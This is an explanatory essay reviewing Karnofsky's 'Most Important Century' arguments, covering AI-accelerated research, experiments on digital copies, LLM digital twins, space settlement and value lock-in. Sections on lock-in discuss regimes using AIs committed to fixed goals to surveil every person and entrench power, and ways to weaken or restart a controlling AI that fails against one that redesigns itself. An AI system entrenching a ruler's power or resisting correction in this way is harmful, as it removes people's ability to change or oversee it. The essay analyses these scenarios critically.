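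AI agents already show some of what copied workers can do, and so far they have sped up some research without causing an economic explosion. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents running one model reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. An earlier model had taken 11 days in September, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The evaluation group METR studied the effect on AI research as a whole in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Lorica (2026) summarises it in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next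 year, but much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The wider economy shows no comparable jump. US output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and Quartz (2026) gives the same figure for the average annual rise since 1947.

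### Experiments on copies

Karnofsky thinks social science lags behind physics and computing mainly because clean experiments on people are so hard to run. Suppose researchers want to know whether meditation makes people happier. People who meditate differ from those who don't in many other ways. Researchers can randomly assign people to meditate, but they need many volunteers for those differences to average out, and the results are often still ambiguous.

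A digital person could make a copy who meditates for several years, then compare the two. At 1,000 times normal speed, three years would take about 26 hours. If the copy was glad to have done it, the original could meditate for a few years too, then make all future copies from the version who had benefited. Social scientists could look for patterns across many such trials, or pay people to take part in planned ones.

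In a footnote on Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes a more radical experiment. Few New Yorkers would let a researcher decide at random whether they moved to Chicago, but digital New Yorkers could stay where they were and send copies. Afterwards, any copy who regretted the move could choose to be replaced by a new copy of the one who stayed. Researchers would have to record the results before any replacements, or their data would leave out most of the copies who were miserable in Chicago.

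Comparing two copies of the same person removes every difference that existed before the experiment, including genes, upbringing, personality and that morning's mood, so a trial could need far fewer people. Suppose wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and meditation adds 2 points on average. An ordinary trial needs about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the gap between a person's two copies has a standard deviation of only 3 points, two copies each of about 20 people would be enough. Karnofsky's claim that experiments could be much smaller and more definitive is therefore sound.

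The method would be especially useful for testing some kinds of bias. Copies of one person could hear the same argument from speakers of different apparent race or gender, and any consistent difference in their verdicts would have to come from the speaker. Karnofsky adds that people might face pressure to take such tests, since others could ask to see their results.

Even a perfect comparison between two copies of you would show only what meditation does for you. To learn what it does for people in general, researchers would need a varied sample, but the first people to upload themselves would probably be an unusual group. Each copy would also know whether it was meditating, so its expectations could affect the result.

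Running copies at high speed would also cut them off from people living at normal speed. To someone running 1,000 times faster than normal, a one-minute phone call from a friend would seem to last almost 17 hours. A fast meditator would have to live alone or among other fast people, and three isolated years might affect happiness more than the meditation did. The comparison copy would have to be equally isolated, and even then the result might not hold for people with ordinary social lives. The Chicago experiment is harder still, because much of the effect of moving comes from new neighbours, colleagues and friends. A fast virtual Chicago would need a whole population of fast digital people, and if its designers made it kinder or tidier than the real city, the experiment would not measure the effect of moving to the real one.

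The copies also have to cooperate. Karnofsky thinks they might because they share the original's goals, care about the original as they would about themselves, or expect a comfortable retirement in return. Since a copy starts in the original's state of mind, people could judge from their own feelings how willing it would be at first. But two years into a tedious experiment, it may want to stop, and without the protections discussed earlier, a researcher could refuse to let it.

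### Language-model imitations of real people

Companies already sell "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people for surveys and market research. Two early studies had promising results. One made twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. On a standard social survey, the twins matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own. The other reported 88%, but its twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects seen in humans.

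Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They created a digital twin of each person by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, beliefs, finances and reasoning. They then put new questions to 1,784 of those people and to their twins, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They scored the twins on accuracy, where 1 means that every twin's answer matched its human's exactly, and on correlation, which measures how well the twins captured differences between people.

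| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were hardly more accurate than twins given a short list of facts such as age, income and politics. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the twins were too well informed and too rational to match the humans. In a new experiment, they did not show the human tendency to stick with a preselected option. They showed it strongly in a classic version of the experiment, probably because the published results were in the model's training data. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but the twins' performance remained modest at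 best.

These results are a good reason not to replace human volunteers with language models, but they are weak evidence about digital people. A twin predicts a person's answers from a record of their earlier ones. Like the language model trained on a diary, it has no access to anything the record leaves out. A successful upload would reproduce the brain processes that led to those answers, so it should respond to a new question as the original person would.

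Researchers would still need to check that an upload behaves like the original person. Peng and colleagues could test their digital twins because the original people were available to answer new questions. If scanning destroys the brain, researchers won't be able to give the original person a new test and will have to compare the upload with what the person did before the scan.

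## Would digital people settle space and freeze their societies in place?

Digital people could live anywhere that computers can run, so they could settle space much more easily than biological people, who would need air, food and medicine on every new world. Karnofsky points out that the materials and energy for building computers are abundant throughout the galaxy. If copying people set off explosive growth, digital people might eventually need more metal and energy than the solar system could supply, and would then have to build spaceships to get more.

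Karnofsky refers readers to Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" for estimates of how many people space could support, though he calls them extremely speculative. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, a huge group of galaxies that includes our own, has 10¹³ stars, and that planet-sized computers built with advanced nanotechnology could perform 10⁴² operations per second around each star. If a human mind needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, these computers could run 10³⁸ people at once. The newer estimate of 10¹⁹ for a brain simulation would cut this to 10³⁶. Bostrom's figure for biological humans, at 10 billion per star, is 10²³.

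Settlement would be slow. In the e-book of his series, *Most Important Century*, Karnofsky allows 1.4 billion years to reach the outer edge of the Milky Way at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, though he thinks this is probably a massive overestimate. He also sees a combined probability of more than 50% that extinction, aliens, an unknown obstacle to space travel or something else will prevent a galaxy-wide civilisation. He still takes the possibility seriously, partly because whoever ran the expansion might be able to choose the settlements' rulers and values for billions of years.

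### A ruler who can reset the world

Karnofsky explains in his main post how a society of digital people could last a very long time without changing. In his example, the leader of a virtual state that has repealed basic rights rewrites the source code of the virtual environment, or sends robots to alter the server, so that nobody else can ever take power. If a rebellion is about to succeed, the software blocks it or returns the whole community to an earlier state, in which the rebels have no memory of rebelling. Outsiders could still hack or destroy the server, but after a long period of space settlement, anyone who wanted to might be light-years away.

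The same software could prevent any dictator from ever taking power. Karnofsky thinks a fair and prosperous civilisation could use it to stay that way for a very long time. But people would have to be right about what to protect. A charter of rights frozen in 1800 would probably have left out women and enslaved people. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill warns that locking in today's best guesses could also permanently preserve some errors that we can't yet see.

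### Why past rulers failed

In a November 2021 follow-up, Karnofsky admits that his first discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". He asks what stopped the many emperors and dictators who would have liked to keep their societies as they were forever, and names five sources of change that technology could greatly reduce or remove.

| Source of change | How technology could remove it |
|---|---|
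| Ageing and death | Digital rulers need not die, so they need not hand over power |
| Population turnover | Without deaths, a territory fills up and no new generation replaces the old one |
| Chaos, or a government's limited control | Whoever runs the server can monitor and control everyone, and rulers can copy themselves to help |
| Natural events | Digital people need few resources and could have enough for billions of years |
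| The search for improvement | Once little is left to improve, a government may prefer to keep things as they are |

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes a much more detailed case. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the paper as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Karnofsky had relied on Riedel's informal notes in 2021, so the paper develops his existing argument and is not independent support for it.

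There is conflicting evidence about how much the deaths of rulers change dictatorships. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, immortality alone would do little to keep Karnofsky's ruler in power, because most dictators lose power in some way other than dying.

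Many rulers lose power because soldiers or officials turn against them. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and his co-authors, argues that a regime could avoid this by giving every essential job to AIs that reliably share its goals. Karnofsky's suggestion that rulers use copies of themselves looks riskier. The paper points out that human goals are partly selfish, so each copy would pursue its own happiness. Copies of someone who wants to be the only ruler could easily become rivals.

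### How long a file can last

An immortal ruler on a secure server would still face hardware faults. Karnofsky's answer is digital error correction, which keeps several copies of anything important and uses them to undo changes in any one. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, and at the end of the year the computers compare all the copies and restore the version most of them contain. The method fails only if more than half go wrong in the same year.

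| Copies | Chance that most fail in one year | Average time until that happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | 3,400 years |
| 7 | 3 in 10 million | 2.9 million years |
| 11 | 4 in 10 billion | 2.3 billion years |
| 15 | 6 in 10 trillion | 1.7 trillion years |

Each extra pair of copies makes failure far less likely, so a society could protect its records for billions of years using few resources. In a reply to a commenter, Finnveden does a similar calculation for a petabyte of data, roughly enough to store one simulated brain. He assumes that five copies are kept in different places, that each has a 0.1% chance of being lost on any given day, and that lost copies are replaced within a day. Under these assumptions, the data has about a 99.96% chance of surviving for a billion years.

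Both calculations depend on the copies failing independently. That is a reasonable assumption for errors caused by cosmic rays, but not for sabotage. Identical copies have identical security flaws, so a hacker who can alter one can probably alter them all. If there were a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of someone doing this, the society would last about 1,000 years on average, whether it kept 11 copies or 11 million. Once the hacker had altered most of the copies, error correction would change the rest to match. Finnveden and colleagues accept that redundancy can't prevent worldwide catastrophes or deliberate attacks. They think a dominant power could suppress most attackers, but they are unsure about cybersecurity, since centralising power might make a single hack more damaging.

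### Keeping minds loyal

Error correction can prevent accidental changes to a digital official's file, but it can't stop the official from reading the news, arguing with colleagues and reconsidering the regime, because a change of opinion isn't an error. Hanson makes a broader version of this point in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 reply to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He says that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, and that software doesn't die either but "consistently rots".

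Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a regime could store a trusted judge, human or AI, and start a fresh copy for each hard decision, so that the judge has had no chance to change. It could also start several copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them discuss the answer. This would also help with a problem in Karnofsky's story, where the software has to detect that power is about to change hands. A judge could notice that the ministers now make every decision, which a simple program might miss if it checked only who holds the title of ruler.

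But if the world has changed a lot, the judge may have to learn a lot before it can decide anything, and what it learns could change its values. A very cautious regime could stop asking new questions, or even halt philosophy and technology altogether. That would be safest for a society content to stay on Earth, since one that wanted to outlive the planet would need enough new technology to leave.

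The three authors consider their arguments about storing information and resisting disruption solid, but are less sure that AIs' goals could stay fixed. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years. They do not claim that anyone would build such a society, and they think it possible that almost nobody would choose a system they couldn't later change.

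Formation Research, which studies the risks of lock-in, accepts the case for digital stability and looks for ways to weaken it. It suggests adding random errors to an AI that controls a society, designing it to wear out, or restarting it at regular intervals. The restarts could easily backfire, because Karnofsky's ruler stays in power by returning the system to an earlier state. A restart would help only if opponents could act before the system regained control. The random errors would probably also make the AI worse at its useful work. A dictator would have no reason to adopt any of these measures, so someone would have to build them in beforehand. Formation Research concedes that its approach fails against an AI that can redesign itself.

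### Is lock-in a one-way street?

Karnofsky gives a reason to expect lock-in eventually, even if most governments don't want it. A society that has avoided lock-in can still choose it later, but a few years under a government that wants it could make it permanent. If each society has a 1% chance of entering lock-in per century, about 37% will still be open after 10,000 years, and almost none after 100,000. Digital people running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 10,000 years in ten calendar years.

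The argument works even if lock-in isn't perfectly permanent. If societies had a 1% chance per century of entering lock-in and a 0.01% chance per century of escaping, they would spend about 99% of their time locked in in the long run. But the risk of entering must stay well above zero. If it started at 1% and halved every century, about 98% of societies would stay open forever. The risk might fall like this if people learned from near misses or built strong protections against dictatorship.

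Finnveden and his co-authors reply that if a society becomes permanently unlikely to enter any of the stable states that once seemed possible, then something about it has already become stable. This is true, but it makes the conclusion much weaker, because both a dictatorship and a constitution that reliably prevented one would count as stability in this sense. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect a few features of society to become fixed eventually, but we can't infer from it whether to expect a tyranny.

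### Competition between societies

Karnofsky names a sixth source of change, competition, which technology seems less likely to remove. Another society can still attack a government that completely controls its own people. Hanson's critique of the digital people post, on his blog Overcoming Bias, emphasised competition. According to Karnofsky, Hanson argued that nearly everyone in such a world would work for almost their whole existence, because the population would grow until people had to work constantly to survive.

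According to a Gizmodo article on Hanson's forecast, easy copying would make the population of ems soar and competition intense. As long as ems earn more than they cost to run, someone can profit by making more. The new copies compete for the same jobs, so pay falls until it barely covers the cost of computing. A society could limit copying and give its members long holidays, but it might then lose a war to a larger society that did neither.

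Karnofsky gives three reasons why military competition might end:

- The first country to develop AI that automates research could gain so large a lead that it took control of everything.
- The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy, perhaps with some way to enforce the agreement.
- Space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack.

The first depends on a very large speed-up in research. Karnofsky suggests that a lead of a few months could be worth several centuries of progress. Turning three months into 300 years would require research to move 1,200 times as fast as it does now. METR's estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 was a factor of about two, which would turn a three-month lead into six months of progress at the old speed. Much faster growth may come later, but Hanson doubts that one group will suddenly pull so far ahead. He adds that even a power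 that ruled all of Earth's civilisation would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues also consider aliens the most likely threat to an otherwise stable society.

An agreement to divide the galaxy would be hard to police, because news of a violation would take years to arrive. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rival powers could jointly design AIs committed to the agreement and give them the weapons to enforce it. This would require a reliable way to give AIs particular goals, and a way for each side to check that the other had not tampered with the design.

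Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* discusses what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical examples include the rise of agriculture. He argues that a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future in principle, and that it is hard to see how to prevent it without any of them. These correspond closely to Karnofsky's three reasons. Neither writer shows that any of the three is likely, so there is still a serious possibility that Hanson is right.

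*AGI and Lock-in* doesn't settle the dispute either. Its argument about resisting attack assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Such an institution could assign an AI to watch every person, which the authors estimate would have taken about $10 an hour per person in rented computing in 2022. For eight billion people, that is about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. The authors expect computing to get much cheaper and the world much richer, so the cost may not be an obstacle for long. But a state with equally powerful rivals couldn't count on being able to watch those rivals' citizens, however much it spent.

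### Three possible futures

Karnofsky replies to Hanson that even endless competition might have a predictable result. He describes three broad types of long-run future. In the first, governments can lock in whatever they choose. In the second, military competition continues and the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings fill most of the galaxy, perhaps doing little except striving for resources. In the third, which he calls "true dynamism", societies stay free and unpredictable, possibly because people deliberately prevented the other two.

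Preventing the second future could make the first more likely. A world government strong enough to stop ruthless competition would also be strong enough to impose its own values forever. Hanson worries more about central powers than about competition. He expects competition to make values converge in the long run, but thinks regulation by central organisations would make this happen much faster. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he criticises MacAskill for wanting institutions that limit competition and encourage reflection without considering this risk. Karnofsky's third future has the same problem, since something would have to enforce the diversity.

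### What remains if lock-in is impossible

A stable, galaxy-wide civilisation is a central claim of the series, but Karnofsky says in the follow-up that most of the argument would hold without lock-in. AI could still transform science this century and lead to a world run by digital people, misaligned AI or something else unlike present-day humans. This century would be our last chance to influence that change, even if billions of unpredictable years followed. He considers lock-in a less important weak point than whether AI can fully automate research.

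He also says he cares more about drawing attention to neglected issues than about whether his title turns out to be true. This is reasonable for a warning, but it makes "most important century" very hard to test. He never gives a way to measure a century's importance, so nobody can compare this one with the fifteenth or the twenty-fifth. In *Most Important Century*, he imagines someone who thinks galactic settlement will take another 100,000 years to begin, and says that in the scheme of things this view is the same as his. The two views may be equivalent for the history of the galaxy, but if settlement is 100,000 years away, any of about 1,000 centuries could be the most important.

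In two of Karnofsky's three futures, this century would be important because lock-in would fix what follows or because endless competition would determine who fills the galaxy. In the third, the future stays open, and he thinks the decision to keep it open might be the most important development of all time. He says the century's importance depends on all three being real possibilities and on this century determining which we get. That condition is more specific than the title, and it could turn out to be false. For example, the world might reach 2100 with advanced AI and several rival powers that could still form a world government, divide up space or keep fighting, so the outcome would be decided in a later century.
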